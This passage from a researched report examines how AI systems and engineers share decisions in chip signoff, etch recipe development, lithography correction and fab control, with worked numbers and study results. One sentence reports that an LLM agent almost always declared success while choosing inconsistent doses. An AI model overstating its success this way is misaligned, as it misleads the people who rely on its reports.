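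Software could learn to estimate the chance of a respin from past projects, but a single company has few of them. Even after 20 tape-outs, its estimate of its own average respin rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is large compared with a threshold of 25 percent. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, which may give them better data. Design software vendors could also pool their customers' records, if the customers agreed to share their failures. Until then, people and AI models both have to estimate from little data, and nobody has shown which does it better.

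### A person's knowledge or a person's signature?

Many people in the industry argue that humans must stay involved because someone has to be accountable. Most of the panelists in Rajendiran's account wanted people to review and sign off on critical decisions, and Cadence tells engineers that signoff will still be theirs. By this argument, a company needs a person's signature whether or not that person's knowledge improves the chip.

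A director who signs whatever an AI system recommends could sign for a hundred chips a year. If she sometimes refuses for good reasons, for example because no one tested the chip for a power loss during a memory transfer, the company also needs her knowledge. The knowledge behind a large chip is spread over dozens of specialists, so a company that relies on it needs far more people than one that needs only a signature.

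Even before AI, directors signed off on chip designs without personally checking the billions of transistors in them. A director relies on the people who lead verification, timing and layout, and they rely on software. If agents replaced some of those people, the director would read the agents' summaries instead, but would be no less accountable.

Accountability can still improve a decision. Three-quarters of projects in the 2024 survey were behind schedule, so teams are often under pressure to tape out, and a person who will have to answer for a respin has a reason to resist. But that person may also insist on another month of checking even when taping out now would lead to less expected delay, since people tend to notice a failed chip more than a late one. Fear of blame also helps only if the person understands the evidence well enough to question it.

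A company could test whether it needs the signatory's review or only the signature. Before each tape-out, the signatory and the AI system would separately write down the chance of a respin and its most likely cause. Doing the same for each block would produce results faster, because a large chip has many blocks. If the signatory's forecasts were no better than the AI's after several projects, the company could keep the signature as a formality and stop paying for the review.

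For now, knowledge seems to matter. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline in first-silicon success is especially sharp at carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that have begun designing their own chips. They hire talented engineers but lack the established chipmakers' experience of which rare cases ruin projects and when coverage is good enough. Foster gives no separate success rates for the two groups, and Siemens sells both tools and training to newcomers. Still, the explanation is consistent with the many faults that come from something nobody thought to check.

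That experience could disappear even if a person still signs off on the design. The panelists expected AI to take over routine verification, which is entry-level work, and worried about how future engineers would become experts. Engineers learn how chips fail largely by debugging them. If agents do the debugging for the next ten years, the person who signs off in 2036 may not have the knowledge to object independently.

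## Developing a manufacturing process

A finished layout is useful only if a factory can make it. Process engineers run trials on wafers to find the recipe for each step in depositing, printing and etching each layer. Equipment makers such as Lam Research do much of this work, because they have to convince chipmakers that a new machine can do the job.

One common step is a plasma etch that cuts a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The machine turns gases into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive molecular fragments. Fluorocarbon gases convert the oxide into vapours that the machine pumps away, but they leave a Teflon-like film that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. If the film is too thin, the hole bulges, and if it is too thick, the etching stops. Adding oxygen thins the film but wears down the mask, so an engineer who corrects one fault can easily cause another.

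### Why data are scarce

Each trial uses a wafer, time on the machine and an electron microscope. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, put the cost at more than $1,000 per trial and write that engineers typically test about a hundred recipes for a process. Eleven settings with 20 values each give about 200 trillion possible recipes, and *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a talk about the same research, puts the number at more than 100 trillion. A layout program can try 48 million arrangements in one run, but that many etching trials would cost $48 billion at $1,000 each.

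Old records are of limited help. In a Silicon Semiconductor interview, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik of Lam said that a recipe would probably not give quite the same result as it had three years earlier, because many of the variables are hidden. Each new stack of materials and each new machine also needs some tuning.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

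Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. A surrogate model uses the results so far to predict how any untested recipe would turn out and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then combines the two numbers into a score. One widely used version is the lower confidence bound:

score(x) = μ(x) − κ × σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted distance between the result of recipe x and the target, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the program favours uncertain recipes. The program runs the recipe with the lowest score and updates the surrogate model with the result.

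Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while B has 0.40 and 0.10. With κ = 2, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.20, so the program tries B, which looks worse but might be much better than predicted. With κ = 0.5, the scores are 0.29 and 0.35, so it tries A. At the start of a project, the surrogate model has almost no data, so nearly all recipes look about equally promising. The program then has to process wafers to learn what an experienced engineer already knows.

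### Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms

Kanarik doubted the claims of Lam's data scientists that AI could make process development cheaper, and proposed a contest to settle the question. Real wafers vary too much for a fair comparison, so the contest used a simulator of the oxide etch. Players chose eleven settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and had to meet six targets at once. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reproduce them:

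| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Depth of the hole | 2,250–2,750 nanometres |
| Etching speed | Over 100 nanometres per minute |
| Mask left at the end | Over 350 nanometres |
| Width at the top | 190–210 nanometres |
| Difference in width between top and bottom | At most 15 nanometres |
| Greatest width | 190–210 nanometres |

A recipe picked at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting all six. Players paid $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch, which could include several recipes. Whoever reached the target for the least money won.

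Six engineers with doctorates took part: three seniors with more than seven years of experience and three juniors with less than one. They changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, and usually submitted four recipes per batch. They approached the target quickly at first, then slowed as they struggled to meet all six requirements together. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, which paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches.

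The three algorithms were versions of Bayesian optimisation. Each was run 100 times, starting with 32 recipes scattered across the range of settings. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than $105,000, and 11 of those 13 used the same algorithm, which combined a flexible surrogate model called a Gaussian process with the lower confidence bound. The researchers let one run of another algorithm continue past the limit, and it needed $739,000 to reach the target.

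The researchers then combined the two approaches by giving an algorithm the best engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting. The engineer had no further say after that. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone.

The narrower ranges were valuable in themselves. The senior-engineer ranges that Gu and colleagues reproduce cover about one thirty-thousandth of the original space, even without counting one setting that was fixed. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random picks within the expert's ranges would have beaten the expert's cost 13% of the time. The best algorithm beat that cost 11% of the time when it searched the whole space.

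### When to hand over

The researchers tried five handover points, A to E. At A, the earliest, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 20% to 43% of runs. The median cost fell as the engineer paid for more data before the handover, up to point C, and then rose.

The V arises because the engineer's trials cost money too. Suppose the engineer has spent $20,000 and finishing with an algorithm would cost another $60,000. If the engineer's next $10,000 of trials cut the cost of finishing to $35,000, the total falls from $80,000 to $65,000. If the $10,000 after that cuts it only to $30,000, the total rises to $70,000. The best time to hand over is when another dollar spent on the engineer's trials would reduce the algorithm's cost by less than a dollar.

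Lam could find the best moment to hand over only by replaying the game hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a real process. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that a wide range of handover points still saved money, so a company doesn't need to get the timing exactly right. A sensible rule might be to hand over when the engineer's progress levels off. Kanarik said that in the fine-tuning stage, experience stopped making a difference and the players' choices looked almost random.

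Engineers may find it hard to leave the algorithm alone after that. It changes many settings at once without explanation, and often tries recipes further from the target before finding better ones. An engineer who steps in too soon could raise the cost. But Kanarik found engineers more than happy to hand over the last 20% of the work, and said in 2023 that Lam was already using the method on real processes, with good results.

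### What the algorithms lacked

The cost comparison favored the engineers. They saw a picture of each hole, while the algorithms received only the six measurements. The algorithms also submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who submitted four together paid $1,250 per recipe. The $105,000 benchmark came from a single run by the best of six engineers, who might not have done as well on a second attempt.

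The most important handicap was that the algorithms started without any knowledge of etching. Kanarik and colleagues suggested building it in and expected this to let engineers hand over to the algorithms earlier. Researchers have since tried several ways of doing this, and the contest is now better evidence about the optimisers of 2023 than about how much of process engineers' knowledge is missing from software.

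### Language models as the expert

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about plasmas and thin films, so they can suggest where to start. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a language model summarised the literature on a thin-film material, then proposed a narrower range for each setting and the first few trials. A Bayesian optimiser continued from there. With the same number of samples, it found better combinations of properties than the same optimiser did when it started from scattered trials, as Lam's algorithms had. The language model did the job of Lam's expert, but it could draw on published papers, and foundries never release the most useful data on their newest processes.

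Language models seem less suited to the later search. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that they stay close to the best result so far, and that they did worse than standard optimisers on physical problems where the best solution was isolated. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites several studies in which a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation did better than Bayesian optimisation alone. It also cites a catalysis contest that a team of experts won against a language model. With 160 experiments each, the experts tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from the model's two runs. The model also made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

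Atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by alternating two gases, is a good test of whether an agent can tune a process alone. Each gas should react until it has covered the surface and then stop, so the task is to find the shortest doses that cover it. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave this task to agents running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, using a simulated machine. The agents usually needed 10 to 15 trials, about as many as a human expert, and half of their final recipes came within 2% of the maximum growth per cycle.

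Yanguas-Gil then changed the simulation so that the film kept growing for as long as the first gas flowed, which means the process isn't working as intended and no dose is long enough. The agents noticed this in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on how strong the effect was. They reasoned correctly from their data, but some never tried a dose long enough to expose the problem. Verification teams also miss bugs when nobody thinks to test the situation that causes them.

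Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the success rate is probably out of date. Variation between runs may be a more lasting problem. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) reports that an agent almost always declared success and came close to full growth, but chose quite different doses across runs from the same starting point. In a factory, doses that are longer than necessary reduce the number of wafers produced per day.

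### Cheaper trials in simulation

Another way to deal with scarce data is to run most of the trials on a computer. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a neural network to imitate an etching machine and a second, very small one to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe. After this training, the method needed only five rounds on the etching machine, which was also simulated. They compare this with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for the engineer, but those two numbers come from Lam's paper, and the five rounds don't include the data needed to train the first network.

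Their recipe also left little margin for error. It produced a hole 2,256 nanometres deep when the minimum was 2,250, so a small drift in the machine could make the hole too shallow. The six targets didn't include a safety margin, but an engineer would probably leave one anyway, because a recipe has to keep working for thousands of wafers.

Simulators can also produce pictures of the hole, but slowly. In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 734 simulated recipes to predict how the cross-section changes as the etch proceeds. The network takes 39 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 1,300 seconds for a full simulation. This comparison overstates the saving, because the network needs the first ten pictures of an etch to predict the next ten. For a new recipe, someone would still have to simulate the first half of the etch.

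A fast simulator is useful only if it matches the real machine. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses a language model to help calibrate simulators of the Bosch process, which alternates etching and coating to make deep holes in silicon. The model receives the difference between simulated and real cross-sections, suggests changes to the simulator's physical parameters, and briefly explains each one. Engineers have traditionally needed a good understanding of the process to choose these changes.

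### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and machines carry out most of it. The published examples make simpler things than chips, but they use real equipment, which has faults that simulations leave out.

Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT used Bayesian optimisation to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics (*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, 2026). The software chose the temperature, the power and two gas flows. People loaded up to five wafers at a time and carried the finished films to an optical instrument. In 66 runs, the system reduced a measure of disorder in the film to 182 millielectronvolts, the lowest reported for this method.

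The researchers then analysed the data and found that the four settings acted almost independently, except that the best temperature depended on the oxygen flow. A person tuned the settings one by one, then adjusted temperature and oxygen together, and reduced the disorder to 163. In Lam's contest, the opposite order worked best, with the engineer going first and the algorithm last. One likely reason for the difference is that the person at NTT already had a map of the process from the machine's experiments. Tuning one setting at a time is also much easier with four settings than with eleven.

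An agent can look for such rules itself. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio et al., 2026) describes an agent that tested conditions it expected to fail as well as ones it expected to work. In 18 autonomous experiments on a battery material, it found a sharp temperature threshold for good crystals and a best range of 650–690°C. An agent that tests its own theory should be less likely to repeat the mistake of Yanguas-Gil's agents.

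*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of who decided what. An agent running on Claude models wrote recipes for a real sputtering machine, which deposits thin films by knocking atoms off a solid target. The mirror had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair was supposed to be 6.85 nanometres thick.

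| People decided | The agent decided |
|---|---|
| Materials, thicknesses and number of layers | How long to deposit each layer |
| Gas pressure and flows | How to start the plasma and set the valves |
| Which calibration data to provide | How to correct the calibration after a bad result |
| When to end the experiments | Whether to retry or abort after a fault |

The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick per pair, mainly because the carbon source was depositing 30% faster than the rate in the laboratory's records. The agent calculated new rates from the measurements. Its next mirror was off by 2.26% and the one after that by 0.79%, both within the 3% limit. The model fees came to $42.

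People still had to fill gaps that the agent could not detect. They amended its instructions seven times, and three of the amendments added process knowledge missing from the records. The agent also completed a run on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass. The researchers never ran the human-written recipe they had planned as a comparison, so nobody knows whether a person would have needed fewer attempts. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

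Together, these projects cover most of what Lam's expert contributed: a sensible starting range, an explanation of each result and a correction when the machine didn't behave as expected. For familiar materials, software could probably now take over much earlier than point C, although none of the projects tested a current language model in Lam's contest or developed an etch for a leading-edge chip.

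### Computational lithography

Engineers long ago automated one part of process development, distorting the mask patterns so that they print correctly. Optical proximity correction software moves the edges of each shape, simulates how the result will print, and repeats this until the print is close enough. It also adds thin bars next to some lines to make them print more consistently. The bars are too narrow to print themselves. A modern chip has billions of shapes, and when NVIDIA announced in 2024 that TSMC was adopting its lithography software, it estimated that a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time.

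Engineers still write the software's instructions, which they also call a recipe. The general settings may take only a few dozen lines, but engineers add a local rule whenever a pattern prints badly, and these rules can run to tens of thousands of lines. A rule that fixes one spot may break another, and the reasons for old rules are often scattered across code, logs and people's memories.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave this job to an agent. It reads the recipe and the location of the worst errors, edits a general setting or adds a local rule, and tests the change with Siemens' commercial software. After each trial it writes down what it learned and under which conditions the lesson applies. They tested it on 20 small pieces of layout for an academic 45-nanometre process, with ten trials for each piece:

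| Method | Worst error, transistor gates | Worst error, first metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Agent without memory of earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| Full agent | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The agent could write new rules, while Bayesian optimisation could search only the settings someone had listed beforehand. This difference wasn't the main reason for the agent's success. In a separate test, adding local rules to the general settings reduced the worst error by only 0.05 nanometres on the gates and 0.6 nanometres on the metal. Even without memory, the agent removed more than half of the error on the gates, so much of the gain probably came from the manuals, layout tools and engineering advice the researchers had supplied.

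The results are all simulated, and an 800 mm² die would contain eight million pieces of this size. A rule that works on one piece could cause problems on thousands of others. But commercial software can simulate those pieces too, so an agent doing this job can find most of its mistakes before anyone makes a mask.

### Choosing a process generation

Engineers can start on recipes only after a foundry's managers have decided what kind of process to build. Three recent decisions affect AI chips in particular:

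- The type of transistor. In a FinFET, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor it surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage but is harder to manufacture.
- Backside power. Foundries can move the power wires underneath the transistors, which leaves more room for signals above. To do this, the factory has to turn the wafer over and grind away nearly all of its silicon.
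- New lithography tools. ASML's high-NA machines print finer lines but expose only half the usual area at once, about 429 mm². A die as large as the one in OpenAI's Jalapeño would not fit into a single exposure.

Samsung and TSMC chose different transistors for their 3-nanometre processes. Samsung moved to gate-all-around transistors and announced the start of production in June 2022, promising up to 45% lower power use than its 5-nanometre process. TSMC had told investors in 2020 that it would keep FinFETs for one more generation because of their maturity, performance and cost. It began volume production in December 2022 and switched to gate-all-around only at 2 nanometres, in late 2025. TSMC won most of the large 3-nanometre customers, including Apple, while the press reported persistent yield problems at Samsung.

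TSMC's caution looks like the better decision, but it is hard to be sure. Samsung might have had low yields with FinFETs too, and its engineers gained years of experience with a transistor that every leading foundry now needs. Simulation can estimate how fast each transistor would switch, but it is much less useful for predicting how many months engineers will need to raise the yield, or whether customers will wait. As with chip architectures, an AI system also has few past decisions to learn from.

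Foundries can put off the choice by developing two versions side by side, but this takes more wafers and more engineers. If software halved the cost of developing recipes, as it did in Lam's simulated etch, a foundry could develop both versions further and compare measured yields instead of forecasts. Managers would then have to guess less, even if they still made the final choice.

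## Controlling production in the fab

A recipe that works in development has to work thousands of times in the fab, the factory that processes the wafers. Machines wear out, films vary and sensors drift, so the process needs constant correction. Software now makes most of these corrections. People deal mainly with conflicting measurements, unfamiliar faults and decisions that could waste a lot of wafers.

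### What software decides

*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an online guide by a fab engineer, follows a lot of 25 wafers through a factory. A manufacturing execution system, the program that keeps track of every lot and the steps it still needs, assigns the lot to a free machine. An automated transport system delivers the wafers. At TSMC this system connects several large fabs, according to TSMC's *Intelligent Operations*. Before the machine starts, software checks that:

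- the machine is working and has approval to run this process
- recent test wafers had the right film thickness, few particles and no metal contamination
- the machine's settings match a stored list.

The software then selects the recipe, so nobody has to tell A1B2C3D4E5 from AIB2C3D4E5. If the finished film seems too thick, a good system measures it again automatically, which delays the lot by about two hours. With an older system, a person has to remeasure it, and the delay is about four hours. If a wafer breaks, a good system inspects the others for particles and determines whether to clean them, while a bad one holds the lot until an engineer has reviewed it.

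The guide's author doesn't work at an advanced fab, so the newest fabs may automate more than the guide describes. The author also thinks a company can automate almost anything in a fab if it assigns enough talented software engineers to it. If so, people still make many decisions only because nobody has written a program to make them, and AI coding agents are making such programs much cheaper to write.

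### Choosing the next lot

Dispatching is the choice of which waiting lot of wafers a machine should process next. This is hard because wafers return to the same machines many times, so a choice made now can cause a queue elsewhere days later.

Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, trained neural networks to make this choice in a simulator built on real industrial data. One of the researchers works at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Whenever a machine becomes free, the network scores the waiting lots, and a filter blocks any choice that would break a hard rule, such as one that protects wafers from corrosion. The researchers tested the networks on ten factory situations that they had kept out of the training data:

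| Method | Throughput compared with first come, first served |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% |
| Shortest job first | +13.9% |
| Best network trained only on records of random choices | +18.0% |
| Best network trained by running the simulated fab | +20.7% |

The best network therefore produced about 6% more than the shortest-job rule, which takes one line of code. That gain would still be worth a lot to a fab that has sold all its output, but no one has confirmed it in a real fab, and many fabs may already use better rules than these two.

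Training rewarded the networks for throughput and for keeping machines busy, but not for meeting delivery dates. Someone still has to decide whether one customer's hot lot should delay five lots belonging to other customers.

TSMC uses NVIDIA's H200 processors for part of its production scheduling, Quartz (2026) reported. NVIDIA credits them with "notable improvements in fab productivity" but gives no figure.

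### A control loop, step by step

Run-to-run control adjusts a recipe after each run, using measurements of the wafers. Suppose an etching machine removes 2 nanometres per second and the target depth is 100 nanometres. The machine also etches 4 nanometres too deep every time, but the controller starts with an estimated offset of zero. It calculates the etching time as

time = (100 − estimated offset) ÷ 2

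and after measuring the result, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = w × (measured depth − 2 × time) + (1 − w) × old estimate

The smoothing weight w sets how much the controller relies on the latest run. With w = 0.5, the error halves each time:

| Run | Estimated offset | Etching time | Depth | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nm | 50 s | 104 nm | 2 nm |
| 2 | 2 nm | 49 s | 102 nm | 3 nm |
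| 3 | 3 nm | 48.5 s | 101 nm | 3.5 nm |

A weight of 1 would remove the whole error after one run, but the controller would also react fully to random measurement errors. If these had a standard deviation of 1 nanometre, they would add 1 nanometre of variation to the etch depth at a weight of 1, about 0.6 at 0.5, and 0.3 at 0.2. But a low weight corrects for wear slowly. If the offset grew by half a nanometre per run, the etch would stay 1 nanometre too deep at a weight of 0.5 and 2.5 nanometres too deep at 0.2. An engineer can choose the weight, or software can work it out from past runs.

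Measurements may also arrive late. If the depth of run 1 became known only after run 4 had started, the first four runs would come out at 104 nanometres. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) derives conditions under which a controller of this type remains stable when the delay varies at random.

Fabs also use feed-forward control, which adjusts a step according to measurements from an earlier one. If a film is 3 nanometres too thick and the etch has to remove the whole film, the software lengthens the etch by 1.5 seconds. The guide describes sending a few wafers ahead of the rest of the lot and using their results to adjust the process for the others.

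### What the measurements leave open

The same three readings could come from a machine with no offset and a sensor that reads 4 nanometres too high. The true depths would then be 100, 98 and 97 nanometres. The controller would continue until the sensor showed 100, when the true depth would be 96. Measuring again with the same sensor would repeat the error, so someone has to suspect the sensor and try a different one, or have written a program that makes this check.

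The wafers might also differ from lot to lot. Suppose only the first lot etched too deeply, because an earlier machine had given it a softer film. The controller would shorten the next run to 49 seconds and etch a normal lot to only 98 nanometres, so the correction would create an error.

When the offset keeps growing, engineers have to decide whether to stop the machine. If a part is wearing out and the offset rises from 4 to 8 and then 12 nanometres, the controller can keep the depth fairly close to 100 nanometres by shortening the etch. The depth readings will look acceptable while the part gets worse, and other properties, such as the shape of the hole, may suffer. An engineer can limit how large a correction the controller may make before it raises an alarm, but choosing that limit requires judging how much wear is safe.

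Stopping a machine to check it also costs money. Suppose the check would cost $60,000 in lost output, and a real fault would ruin 50 wafers worth $10,000 each before the next measurement. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 12% (60,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.12). Software can do this calculation instantly, and for a common alarm it can estimate the chance from past cases. When the fab has never seen an alarm before, there are no past cases to use, so an engineer has to reason from how the machine works, though a language model could attempt the same reasoning.

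### Fault detection and virtual metrology

Fault detection software monitors the machine's own signals, such as pressure, power and gas flow, so it can react to a problem before anyone measures a wafer. The guide describes a hypothetical fab with 1,000 machines and 250 signals per machine, which would record about 1,000 terabytes a year. If every signal followed a normal distribution and the alarm limits were three standard deviations from the average, checking all 250,000 signals once would produce about 675 false alarms. Checking them every hour would produce about 16,000 a day. Engineers have to widen the limits, ignore some signals or look for unusual combinations, and each choice risks missing a real fault.

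Machine learning helps engineers manage combinations of process variables. Desineni and Tuv of Intel list process control based on many variables at once among the company's uses of AI in its factories, and TSMC's *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes AI systems for detecting and classifying faults. Neither source gives a measured result. The packaging company Amkor reported that data analysis and fault detection raised its process engineers' productivity by 60%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry*. That is a large saving of labour, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults the software found that engineers would have missed.

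Virtual metrology predicts a wafer's measurements from the machine's signals and data from earlier steps. Fabs physically measure only some wafers, so good predictions give the controller data on the rest without the delay of measuring them. SEMI, the industry's trade association, reports an example in which virtual metrology predicted the frequency of radio filters with an error below 0.02%, though a radio filter is much simpler than an AI chip.

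AI is still less useful for measuring wafers than for finding defects, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Models Transform Defect Inspection And Review, But Can Fail To Scale*. Spotting a particle requires pattern recognition, while measuring a film requires an accurate number that engineers can trace to a physical standard. A model that predicts etch depth may also become inaccurate after maintenance changes how its input signals relate to the wafer. Fabs therefore still need some real measurements, and someone has to decide how many to take.

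### Tracing a fault through hundreds of steps

An excursion is most expensive when it goes unnoticed. If a machine near the start of the process damages wafers in a way that only the electrical tests at the end can detect, it may damage weeks of production before anyone knows. Engineers then have to work backwards through hundreds of steps to find the cause.

The pattern of failed dies on a wafer often helps engineers identify the fault, because different faults leave different patterns. Intel's engineers had catalogued dozens of these patterns, but they had time to examine only some of the wafers. *Transforming Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI* (Kalvari, Lotan et al., 2021) describes a system that examines every wafer from Intel's leading products and recognises known patterns with more than 90% accuracy. In late 2021 it labelled about 2,500 wafers a day. It also reported unfamiliar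 patterns, but engineers still had to find their causes. They then added each new pattern to the catalogue and retrained the system, so that all of Intel's fabs could use the diagnosis.

The electrical tests can narrow the search further. According to the guide, an abnormal threshold voltage (the voltage at which a transistor switches on) points to the gate oxide, which perhaps only one or two machines in the fab produce. Engineers can then check those machines' signals and maintenance records.

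Without such a clue, they can look for a machine that all the bad lots have in common. Suppose there are 500 steps, each with four interchangeable machines, and the fab assigns lots to them at random. For any one step, the chance that five lots all went through the same machine is 4 × (1/4)^5, or 1 in 256. So over 500 steps, about two machines will match by coincidence, in addition to the one that caused the problem. With ten bad lots, the chance of a coincidental match falls to about 1 in 500, but the fab would have to wait for five more lots to fail. An engineer who knows what each machine does can often rule out the coincidences sooner.

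AI systems are beginning to take over this reasoning. *SemiFA* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses a defect in the following way:

1. A vision model describes and classifies the defect.
2. The agent retrieves the machine's recent alarms and sensor readings.
3. It finds the five most similar past defects, along with their causes.
4. A language model produces a ranked list of possible causes, with evidence for each.

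The developers told the language model to look for links between alarms and the shape of a defect. For example, a drift in the plasma's electrical impedance can leave a ring of defects on the wafer. Some of the expertise is therefore in their instructions. The agent uses LLaVA-1.6, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a newer model might need less of this help. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a similar assistant that searches past cases and suggests the next analysis step to an engineer.

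Slides, apparently Intel's, from a conference held by the factory-software company PDF Solutions (2025) describe language models that use past cases and maintenance data to respond to machine errors. The slides forecast a 4–7% benefit in "MA", probably machine availability. An Intel keynote abstract, ISES's *Optimizing Yield at Scale Using Digital Twins*, says that the complexity of the company's 18A process makes manual yield tuning difficult, but gives no results for the AI methods meant to replace it.

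Factory data may limit these systems more than the models do. PDF Solutions estimates that over 70% of the industry's AI projects stall after a pilot because data is fragmented, factory systems are old, experts are short of time and plans for using AI company-wide are unclear. The company sells a remedy, so its estimate may be high, but Marc Jacobs, one of its directors, gave Semiconductor Engineering a plausible reason. A human analyst notices when two records don't fit together and works around the problem, while an automated system never receives the missing context. Current language models can also notice some of these mismatches if they have access to both records.

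### Hold, scrap or continue?

Software can put a suspect lot on hold without human approval. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* describes two such systems in the company's packaging factories. One is built into the machine and isolates material as soon as it finds a defect, and the other examines images after a processing step and holds suspect lots. At Nordson, a solder inspection company, a model trained on many customers' X-ray images finds voids in solder bumps within milliseconds and with 90% accuracy. Well-run factories produce few examples of defects, so pooling customers' images or generating artificial ones helps make up for the shortage.

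Deciding what to do with a held lot is harder. Suppose a wafer needs another $8,000 of processing and would sell for $20,000 if healthy. If it is damaged, only three-eighths as many chips will work and it will sell for $7,500. The fab should scrap a wafer that is certainly damaged, because finishing it would lose $500. If the chance of damage is 50%, the expected sale price is $13,750 and the fab should continue. The money already spent on the wafer doesn't affect either decision.

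This calculation is less reliable when tests might miss the damage. A particle could thin a wire so that the chip passes every test but fails after a year in a data centre. An engineer must then weigh the value of the wafer against the cost of a failure at a customer's site, with little data on its likelihood or consequences. A cautious company might scrap a wafer lot even if the simple calculation favours keeping it.

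### Which defect to attack first

Yield learning means finding what ruins chips and removing the causes one by one. Intel's system ranks patterns by how much they reduce yield, which helps engineers set priorities, though the most damaging defect isn't always the best one to start with.

An 8 cm² die might have three kinds of randomly scattered defect, with densities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 per square centimetre. About 45% of dies would then have no defects. Eliminating the most common kind would raise this to 67%, and eliminating the next most common instead would raise it to 57%. If the most common kind would take six months to fix and the next most common would take one, and the team can work on only one at a time, it should start with the one-month job. Over the seven months, the fab would get about 15% more good dies than with the opposite order. The team should fix the most common defect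 first only if that would take less than about 1.8 months.

Estimating these times is the difficult part, because nobody knows how long a repair will take until they know the cause. Engineers usually have to confirm the cause and test the remedy on experimental wafers, which can take weeks. The guide describes fabs approving a change only after the electrical results look right, so even if a program suggests ten good remedies in a minute, engineers still have to wait for the wafer results. The program could save time by suggesting a better first experiment.

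### What "lights-out" means

A lights-out factory could operate in the dark because nobody has to be on the production floor. Mark da Silva of SEMI told Semiconductor Engineering that this wasn't a realistic goal, and preferred to define a fully automated factory as one that can run without intervention for a period. SEMI has since become more optimistic, and its report on a more recent conference session describes lights-out operation as a concrete engineering roadmap.

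The clearest achievements in lights-out operation are in packaging. ASE began investing in it in 2015, and by 2021 had 25 lights-out factories and more than 600 trained automation engineers. Packaging is in some ways harder to automate than wafer processing, because the trays and frames that carry the chips change from step to step. Won Lee of Amkor said that a factory with an empty floor may still employ people to oversee the control systems, maintain the equipment, check quality and manage supplies.

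Wafer fabs have automated most of their transport but still need people on the floor. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reported in November that Samsung still uses people to maintain machines, supply parts and look after the building's systems. The company has set up a robotics team to reduce this manual work. It plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and start using robots in its fabs in 2028. The robots are likely to be used first for preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

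*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Samsung is aiming for unmanned fabs by 2030 and links the plan to a dispute over bonuses. That would leave only two years between the first robots and a fab without workers. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper report, says Samsung has also built a platform that shares live process data with its suppliers, as a step towards running fabs with AI. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly working together on charging standards for mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Rivals would have little reason to do this unless they all expected to buy a lot of robots.

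A fab's remaining need for human judgment would be better measured by how long it could run without people making decisions than by how empty its production floor is, since the engineers who trace excursions already do much of their work at a desk. Suppose each lot goes through 1,000 steps, and one step in 10,000 ends in a hold that only a person can clear. With nobody to clear holds, the fab would lose hardly any output in a day. Over a full production cycle of three or four months, almost 10% of lots would get stuck, and more would follow whenever an excursion went uncorrected.

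## Equipment, maintenance and know-how

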